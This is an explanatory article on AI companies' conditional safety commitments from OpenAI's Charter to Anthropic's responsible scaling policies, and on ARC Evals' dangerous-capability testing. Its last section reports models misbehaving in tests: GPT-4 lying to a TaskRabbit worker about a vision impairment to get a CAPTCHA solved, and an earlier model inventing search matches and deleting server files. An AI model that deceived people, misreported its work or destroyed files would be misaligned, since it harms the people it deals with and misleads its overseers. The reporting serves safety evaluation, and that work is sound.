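# Conditional safety commitments by AI companies before responsible scaling policies

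## What is a conditional safety commitment, and what had AI companies promised by 2022?

A conditional safety commitment, or if-then commitment, is an AI developer's promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. The best-known examples are responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a company sets out which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections and when it would be too dangerous to continue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first RSP in September 2023. AI companies had been making promises with some of the same features since 2018, when OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, published its Charter.

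### Trigger and obligation

A conditional commitment consists of a trigger, which is the condition that brings it into force, and an obligation, which is what the company must then do or stop doing.

Suppose a company promises that if one of its systems can replicate autonomously, the company will spend at least 5% of the training cost on security audits, over one month, before deploying the system. Replicating autonomously means, roughly, that a system with access to its own weights (the numbers it learned in training) could run itself on rented computers and earn enough to pay for them and for further copies. For a $100 million training run, the company would have to spend at least $5 million on audits.

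Even a rule this short leaves a lot undecided. Somebody has to determine whether the system has the ability, and a half-hearted test may miss something that a determined outsider could bring out later. The company could instead use a proxy for the ability, such as the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. The rule also requires the company to pay for the audits, but not to pass them. A stricter version would forbid deployment until the auditors had tried and failed to steal the model.

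A fuller list of what such a promise needs comes from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which the organisation published in September 2023, when it was still ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It asked for five things:

- limits: which observations about dangerous capabilities would show that it is, or may well be, unsafe to keep scaling up
- protections: which of the company's current safeguards it needs in order to contain catastrophic risks
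- evaluation: how the company will catch early warning signs in time
- response: whether the company is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and the protections cannot catch up quickly
- accountability: how people with a stake in the policy can verify that the company is following it, how outsiders can criticise it, and what stops the company from changing it in a rush or out of sight

Limits and evaluation together make a working trigger, and protections and response specify the obligation. The basic if-then formula doesn't include accountability. ARC Evals wrote the list after the promises of 2018 to 2022, so it is a slightly unfair standard for those promises, but it makes it easy to see what they lacked.

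### The "stop competing" clause in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's Charter is a short set of principles to guide the company as it tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Most of the principles are general, but one is a conditional commitment. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

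The likely reasoning is that two closely matched developers each have a reason to skip a month of testing, because the other might skip it. If one stops competing and lends its staff to the other, the remaining developer has time to do the testing. This helps only if that developer would use the time for safety, which is presumably why the clause covers only projects with good values and some caution.

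The clause does not say who decides whether it applies. OpenAI named nobody to estimate a rival's chance of success and gave no method for doing so, and a rival two years from AGI may well keep the evidence secret. OpenAI also gave no test for whether a project is value-aligned. By default, OpenAI makes both judgements, though it has the most to lose if the clause applies. The Charter also commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and the more it succeeds, the less likely the clause is ever to apply.

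The clause is triggered by a rival's progress rather than by a danger OpenAI has found in its own model, which is odd by later standards. If OpenAI trained a system that could design a pathogen while no rival was close to AGI, the clause would not require it to do anything. METR's 2023 guidance nearly reverses the clause. Under that guidance, a company that finds dangerous abilities it cannot contain should pause, though other developers' progress may, in some scenarios, excuse it for continuing. It would first have to exhaust the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

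The clause seems to have come under strain early. In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a founder of Anthropic, gave its chief executive, Sam Altman, a ranked list of safety demands during negotiations with Microsoft. The first demand was to keep the clause, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage at length in *OpenAI #16*. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman directly that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this, and Amodei now runs a competitor, so his account is not neutral. A veto on mergers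 would still let OpenAI help another developer in lesser ways, but it gave Microsoft, a partner with its own commercial interests, control over the strongest form of help.

Farrow and Marantz also suggest that the clause's condition had arguably been met by June 2025, when Altman wrote on his blog, about artificial superintelligence, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The argument is a bit loose, since Altman was describing the whole field, not estimating one rival's chances. But OpenAI kept competing, and nobody outside the company had the authority to say whether the clause applied.

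OpenAI's newest statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, omits the Charter's promise. It lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman comes closest to the old clause when he writes that he expects OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have sufficiently solved serious alignment or safety problems, "before proceeding further with our work". In one respect this is closer to an RSP than the Charter was, because the trigger would be an unsolved safety problem rather than a rival's lead. But it is a forecast, with no stated condition and no promise to stop anything. Altman writes that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but he does not mention the Charter or explain why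 the clause is missing.

It is hard to say whether the Charter still stands. In June 2026, two months after the new principles came out, OpenAI had the Charter's full text on its website, including the clause. But on its public policy page, OpenAI presents the five newer principles as the ones that guide how it builds AI.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In the Charter, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. It did so within a year. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (another name for the weights) that could continue almost any text for a page or more. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model, the dataset and the training code because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate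 others online, and automate spam and phishing. It released a much smaller version instead, and described the decision as an experiment that it was not sure was right.

In May, OpenAI turned the experiment into a procedure it called staged release, in which it would publish a family of models one at a time, smallest first, and study the effects before the next step. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes the purpose as allowing time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. The whole sequence took nine months.

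| Step in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI set something close to a trigger at the August step. It planned to release the full model in a few months, but wrote that a finding from a research partner, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could plausibly change the plan. Four institutions were studying the full model under agreements with the company. Cornell University studied whether readers believe the model's text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists could use the model, the University of Oregon studied its bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection of its text.

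Some of the results were unwelcome. In the Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on chosen texts) to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had written in August that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

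OpenAI released the full model anyway. Readers had rated its output 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already in circulation, so the increase looked small. The company had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and thought publishing the model would help people working on detection.

That may well have been the right call, but OpenAI had never named a result that would stop the release. When a partner reported a worrying finding, OpenAI did not change its plan. It also kept to the plan even though other developers had released larger language models since August, which removed much of the reason for waiting. OpenAI finished the sequence mainly to give the field a complete test case.

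Outside researchers had been arguing about the approach all year. Some dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), and it did attract headlines like The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The more serious objection was that holding a model back achieves little if others can rebuild it. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, had rebuilt GPT-2 by late August and made his version open source. He argued that withholding the original slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also thought staged release would do little good because the work was so easy to replicate, but she saw some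 value in the precedent.

OpenAI had conceded in February that others could reproduce its results. It claimed only that staging would limit who did so first and buy time for discussion. This claim has some support, since by the August release the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size copy. Jack Clark, then its policy director, gave another reason for the staged release. He said that if researchers ever built AGI, they would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and somebody had to create the first ones. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its term for releasing systems step by step and learning from their use.

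OpenAI chose the partners and made the decisions throughout. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing access after an unflattering report.

### From publishing models to renting access

A company cannot take back weights once they are public, and it may lose control of them sooner than it planned. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, with a hosted version first and the weights to follow. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

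From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API, which let developers send requests to a model running on the company's own systems. OpenAI now expanded access in stages by group of users instead of by model size, and it could cut off customers who misused the model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes starting with small private betas, reviewing what customers wanted to build, and limiting how much text they could generate.

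OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not prepared for. It had capped the length of outputs because it expected political disinformation, but a pilot study then showed that the cap made little difference to violations. Meanwhile, it ran into spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. Some harms only show up in use, which is a decent argument for going slowly. But OpenAI's advance list of dangers had been partly wrong, which suggests that it is also hard to write triggers in advance.

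On 2 June 2022, the language model providers OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs issued joint principles for deployment. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommends that providers publish rules against misuse and build systems to enforce them, evaluate models and document their weaknesses, share what they learn, and treat data labelers decently. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied supportive statements. The principles were not conditional, since they applied equally to providers of weak models and providers of very dangerous ones. The three companies offered them as recommendations, expected them to change significantly, and appointed no one to check whether providers followed them.

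Both staged release and the 2022 principles govern release and barely restrict training. OpenAI had trained the full GPT-2 before it published the smallest version, and at every later stage it was deciding who should get the model. The joint principles ask developers to reduce sources of bias in their training data, but they don't require a developer to postpone or stop a training run because of a test result. GPT-3 is a small example of this gap. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had first thought of the model as an internal research artifact, and so had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have.

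If the worst use of a model is spam, a check at release is probably enough, since the model does no harm until somebody has access to it. That check is not enough when a model is a risk merely by existing, and METR gives the example of one that could help someone build a bioweapon. A thief could steal the weights even if the company never released the model, so the company would need strong security before building it and reliable safeguards before letting even its own staff use it.

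### The joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI

The arrangement from these years that most resembles an RSP was an internal one, the Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft runs jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft described the board in a paper for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit and said its processes date from 2021. The two companies defined capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one must go through a review before its first release or a later deployment. Staff document how they identified, measured and managed the risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations "as appropriate", and reviewers also look for capabilities that the developers may have missed. Microsoft reports that several frontier models, including GPT-4, went through this process.

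The trigger in Microsoft's paper depends on what the company's own model can do, unlike anything in the Charter or the GPT-2 releases. But it only requires the company to hold a review, and the paper does not specify the thresholds or the findings that would block a release.

In late 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to the New Yorker investigation as summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. In the passage that thezvi quotes, an employee pulled aside Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters, "It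 just was kind of completely ignored."

The evidence for this is fairly good. The reporters drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, and Hilton spoke under his own name. Fortune (2023) also found a post of 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's support forum, in which a user in India complained that a chatbot named Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, but it resembled replies that users of the new Bing got three months later.

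The identity of the model Microsoft was testing is less certain. The New Yorker passage calls it "an early version of ChatGPT", but Microsoft said in 2023 that Sydney was a chat feature based on earlier models, and that it had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020. The forum post fits either account.

A second alleged lapse has weaker support. In the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports this as an assumption the lawyer put to an expert witness, not as a proven fact.

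Microsoft's summit paper records the review of GPT-4 but does not mention the test in India. Both accounts could be true if the review came after the test. But a reader of the paper in 2023 would have had no way to learn that the process had ever failed. OpenAI's directors, who were supposed to oversee the company, had depended on an employee to tell them about the failure.

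## What did OpenAI and Anthropic say in early 2023 about when they would hold back?

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and the chatbot soon threatened some users. Over the next few weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a long statement on why they were building systems they thought could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI made one vague promise about releasing models, while Anthropic announced that it would soon make a promise about developing them. Anthropic's promise became the first responsible scaling policy.

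### OpenAI's promise to change its plans

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. It said that releasing successively stronger systems would let people and governments adapt while the stakes were fairly low, and would leave fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". It also said it would operate as if the risks were existential.

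OpenAI devoted one sentence to when this argument for releasing models might no longer hold. It wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift at some point, for example because releases were helping malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. In that case, it said, "we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment".

This is a weak conditional commitment. OpenAI did not explain how anyone would measure the balance and, as with the Charter, named no outside judge. It also did not say how its plans would change. Because the promise covers only deployment, OpenAI could release models more slowly, or stop releasing them and keep training stronger ones for its own use. In a draft that Altman circulated beforehand, OpenAI promised only to change "our plans". One reader told him this was too vague to understand. The published version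 adds "around continuous deployment", which narrows the promise without making it much clearer.

The same text lists several measures that look far more like a later safety policy. OpenAI did not promise any of them.

| Measure | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|
| Independent audits before releasing a new system | "important that efforts like ours submit" to them |
| Independent review before training a future system | "may be important" at some point |
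| A limit on how fast the computing used for new models grows | may be important for "the most advanced efforts" to agree on |
| Public standards for stopping a training run, releasing a model or withdrawing one | "important" |
| Government insight into very large training runs | "important" |

OpenAI came closest to a promise on audits, which it said it would discuss in more detail later that year. The limit on computing would probably have restrained it most, because it would have allowed more time to study each model before a much stronger one arrived. But OpenAI made the limit depend on an agreement among the leading developers and did not offer to start one. OpenAI also described a public standard for stopping a training run, which is roughly what an RSP contains, but did not adopt one.

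### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Anthropic set out its own reasoning on 8 March in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), beginning with the speed of AI progress. The computing used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and some of Anthropic's founders had helped to establish scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing and data. Anthropic guessed that the largest training runs would grow another 1,000-fold in five years, compared with about 250-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%, but admitted that this estimate relied on intuition and might be biased by its work on AI.

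It then argued that nobody knows how to make very capable systems behave well. People overseeing a system more competent than themselves would struggle to spot its mistakes, just as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Fast progress would make matters worse if it set off races in which companies or countries deployed untrustworthy systems.

Despite these reasons not to build such systems, Anthropic argued for building them because it believed safety research needs frontier models, meaning models at least as capable as the best existing ones. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself using a written set of principles, work only on large models. Anthropic also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing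 evidence of the danger. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to retrain a model and examine its internal workings. Anthropic concluded that a safety-minded company has to build frontier models itself, while trying not to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

The claim that safety research needs frontier models is the easiest part to dispute. Scott Alexander discussed OpenAI's version of it on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He wrote that the safety researchers he had talked to already had enough to do with existing models. They could probably do better work with stronger ones, but they would have been happiest with more time before the next generation. A few conversations are weak evidence, but they suggest that the need for frontier models was less pressing than Anthropic implied.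 Even if the research does need a frontier model, a company can study one without selling it.

### Holding back the first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so it generally kept its capabilities research private and was cautious about demonstrating what frontier models could do. It began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

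Anthropic may well have lost an advantage by waiting, since it might have released a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. But the condition for releasing Claude depended on other companies' progress and did not require Claude to become any safer. If every developer followed the same rule, nobody would go first, but one company unwilling to wait would allow all the others to release their models too.

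The episode also fits a broader impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi cites Ruben Bloom, who says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to this. By 2026 its models were clearly at the frontier. thezvi accepts that Anthropic may never strictly have promised to hold back, but argues that it knew people were making major life decisions in the belief that it would, and did not correct them.

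### Three scenarios

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard AI safety would turn out to be. It described three possibilities and what it would do in each:

- optimistic: existing safety methods are already largely sufficient, so a catastrophe from a safety failure is very unlikely. Anthropic would help to bring about AI's benefits sooner, reduce nearer-term harms, and perhaps shift its effort towards advising policymakers.
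- intermediate: a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the risks and find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems.
- pessimistic: safety is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic would gather as much evidence of this as possible and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the problem were slightly less hopeless, it might instead support halting AI progress while safety research caught up.

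Holding back matters most in the pessimistic scenario, for which Anthropic wrote that "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". The "we" seems to mean humanity. In describing its own role, Anthropic mentioned providing evidence and warnings but did not explicitly promise to stop its own training.

It would also be hard to know which scenario is real. Anthropic noted that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes even very hard behavioural tests could be safe or could be pretending to be. Anthropic thought these cases would be nearly impossible to tell apart without interpretability research, which studies what is happening inside a model. It therefore resolved to act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. That is a sensible default, but it does not specify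 any finding that would make the company stop.

### The "externally legible commitments"

The closest Anthropic came to saying when it would hold back was a plan to make "externally legible commitments" in the near future to build models past some capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety.

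"Externally legible" presumably means that outsiders could read the commitments and tell whether Anthropic was keeping them. The trigger would be an ability of Anthropic's own model, rather than a rival's progress as in OpenAI's Charter. The commitments would apply to development, so Anthropic couldn't satisfy them by training a dangerous model and keeping it private. Both are large improvements on what OpenAI had offered two weeks earlier. But Anthropic was only planning to make these commitments, and had not yet chosen the threshold, the standards or the evaluator. It also did not mention whether a bad evaluation could block anything.

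### Is a promise that binds only later worth anything?

Alexander compared OpenAI's statement to one in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The promise doesn't require the company to change anything today, so it can keep pumping oil. There may never be an obvious moment when the threat becomes real, and a company that profits from waiting will be inclined to think the moment hasn't come.

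A defender of OpenAI could reply that warming does harm all along, while AI is harmless until it reaches some level of ability. Alexander answered that even harmless chatbots speed up the field and so leave safety researchers less time. Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would cut that time from twenty years to eight, though he thought they had probably overreacted.

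He also took seriously the best argument for waiting, which is that research on the last systems before the dangerous ones should be more useful than research on today's. A cautious company in the lead might therefore do best to keep its lead for now and use it to slow down when dangerous systems are close. But leads had not lasted; competitors had matched OpenAI's language and image models within months. The plan also requires the company to give up lucrative products just when the stakes are highest.

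Andy Matuschak's April 2023 notes on Core Views, titled *Anthropic*, made a similar complaint. He found no discussion of the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders or employees, all of whom he expected to gain from going faster. He wanted to know how they would resist those incentives, if they planned to. Anthropic had mentioned competitive races as a danger, but it wrote little about its own conduct beyond saying that such concerns shaped its governance, hiring and partnerships. Matuschak also quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka worried that Anthropic's plan relied on trusting its leaders, whose character he could judge only slightly better than that of the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had just collapsed in a fraud.

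Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, thought it was an advantage that conditional commitments would require little of companies at first. Developers and their critics disagree about how soon dangerous abilities will arrive and how hard it will be to control them, but they can still agree on what to do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. A developer who thinks such abilities are far off expects the promise to restrict it little, while a worried developer gets a safeguard. Barnes also hoped that shared conditions would reduce the pressure to race, since each company could expect its rivals to stop at the same point. Governments could later make a standard compulsory if friendly companies had already signed up to it.

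Her argument depends on tests that people trust, and Barnes thought the main obstacles were poor measurement and distrust of auditors. It also depends on companies keeping the promise once that means giving up a lot, and here Alexander's objection still applies. A developer who signed because danger seemed remote will have to give up much more than expected if the danger arrives early, and will then have the strongest reason to back out.

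Alexander proposed "firmer trigger-action plans", settled in advance so that nobody could change the conditions later. He still welcomed OpenAI's statement and thought people should try to hold the company to it.

### The promise in RSP 1.0

Anthropic published a plan of that kind, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) credited the framework to ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. The policy replaced the capability threshold of Core Views with a series of AI safety levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2.

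A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half the tasks in a test for early signs of autonomous replication. Anthropic would then need security strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the model's weights. It could not deploy the model until thorough red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, had found no risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic became able to build such models before it had these protections in place, it committed, in bold type, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

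The policy changed Anthropic's behaviour. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, which are filters that block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that the burden was reasonable and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. Activating the safeguards is decent evidence that a company can keep a promise after it becomes burdensome. But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

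Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

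### Giving up the promise in RSP 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the commitment to pause. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still has to maintain its ASL-3 protections but, as Williams and Freund point out, protecting model weights against theft by states is now only a recommendation. In return, the company must publish a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Core Views had seemed to promise outside review for every model past the threshold, but the new policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report.

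Anthropic said its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped develop the idea of RSPs in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He argues that it is hard to write good binding promises about a future this uncertain, and that a bad one can force a company to do the wrong thing. In his view, if Anthropic paused alone, competitors close behind would see an opportunity, and the public would probably think it was raising a false alarm, since the evidence is still ambiguous. He is open to a unilateral pause in some circumstances, but doesn't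 think anyone can specify them well enough in advance.

Karnofsky also thinks the old policy was distorting Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Staff had a powerful reason not to find a model dangerous, because that finding could force the company to stop. He does not believe they made unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure. This is probably his best argument, and it applies to any burdensome promise whose trigger the company judges for itself. Weakening the obligation is one solution, but another is to let an independent body decide whether the trigger has been met, much as Anthropic had proposed in 2023. Karnofsky replies that such review is still experimental and that suitable reviewers are scarce.

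Many of the critics don't want Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would. Habryka, whom thezvi quotes at length, calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objects that the company benefited from a promise and then broke it. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the responsible scaling policy bound the company. In 2023, when a critic wrote that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence in bold. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

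The critics are more persuasive on this point. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but a company that prints a commitment in bold can't expect readers to give equal weight to an exception in a footnote. Karnofsky himself accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. Williams and Freund, who had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, came to prefer that it honestly back away from its commitment rather than make a promise it would not keep. They still worry that a report admitting unacceptable risk will alarm people much less than a pause would.

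### What has happened since version 3.0

In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. In version 3.2, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request external review of the risk reports. The policy reached version 3.4 by July.

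On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met one of the policy's most serious thresholds, at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold, though it was uncertain. Karnofsky had expected that under the old policy, a similar finding about a model would force a pause or slowdown. Version 3.0 only requires Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap.

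On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its next model will be six weeks late, and more than 100 staff are moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). In April, thezvi had promised to admit that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost, but six weeks is probably too short to settle whether he was wrong.

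In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". That is more than Anthropic promised for its pessimistic scenario in 2023, but the company would still judge for itself whether the condition had been met.

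## How were tests for dangerous capabilities meant to decide what a company may train and release?

A company that promises to hold back once its models become dangerous needs a way to tell whether they have. ARC Evals was building tests for this in early 2023. That May, 21 researchers described how a developer could use such tests at every stage, from planning a model to withdrawing it.

### Working backwards from a catastrophe

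Under Beth Barnes's plan for ARC Evals, her team would identify the most plausible way for the next generation of models to cause a catastrophe, work out what a model would need to be able to do to cause it, and design a concrete test for that ability with a threshold. As long as a model stayed below the threshold, the team could rule out that family of catastrophes. The team would repeat the exercise for each new generation.

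The first threshold was autonomous replication. Many of the scenarios include a stage in which a model spreads copies of itself and becomes hard to shut down, and Barnes expected this ability to arrive before some of the more frightening abilities. For example, a model that can't make a small change to its own program without breaking it is unlikely to redesign itself into something far more intelligent. She acknowledged that the threshold misses some dangers. A model could help somebody build a bioweapon, or push millions of users towards an opinion, without being able to replicate on its own.

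To test for replication, researchers connected a model to a program that let it run commands on a server, reason in writing and hand subtasks to copies of itself. Then they gave it a task and watched where it failed. In one early test, they asked text-davinci-003, then among the most capable public models, to add a small feature to its own program. One copy searched the code, found nothing, and summarized matches that didn't exist. The model also tended to delete all the files on the server it was running on.

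The researchers often had to intervene. They intercepted the model's emails and played the recipients themselves, so that it couldn't scam a stranger. They also corrected some of its mistakes to see whether it would then finish the task or run into more problems, which gave them a rough idea of how far it was from the threshold. These interventions made the tests expensive and rather subjective. The expense didn't bother Barnes much, since a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could spend a few percent of that on checking it. Subjectivity was a harder problem, because a standard shouldn't depend on whether the auditor likes the company. She wanted to make the procedures as detailed as possible, but expected that they would always require some trust.

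Barnes applied the threshold to training in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk. Once models were significantly more capable than GPT-4, she said, a developer should scale one up only if careful tests had put it below the threshold, or if the developer could disclose another good argument that the larger model would be safe. Even then, the developer should scale up in fairly small steps, with a check at each, rather than use 100 times as much computing at once. She wanted tests before training as well as before release because letting a company's own staff or early customers use a dangerous model could be almost as risky as giving it to everyone.

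### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

OpenAI gave ARC Evals early access to several versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023. ARC Evals tested them on tasks that included making sensible high-level plans, installing another language model on a new server, and tricking a particular person with a phishing message. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the tested versions were "ineffective" at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

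In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 could deceive somebody to complete a task, but weaker evidence that it could act alone. Barnes explained that the team had no good way to connect it to the internet, so a person acted as its web browser and followed its instructions.

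ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4, so its testers corrected by hand the mistakes they thought extra training would remove. They also never got the final version, which could handle more text at once and was sometimes better at solving problems. Weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions they tested. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC Evals would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. It released GPT-4 without waiting for those tests, and it had not named a result that would have stopped the release.

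ARC Evals also tested Claude before its wider release, according to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). Later that year, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reported more detailed results for two versions of GPT-4 and for Claude 1.3, which was not the version ARC Evals had tested before release. The models completed only the easiest of 12 tasks. The released GPT-4 did better than the early version, so the missing access had mattered. The team warned that its results gave no good assurance about the next generation of models.

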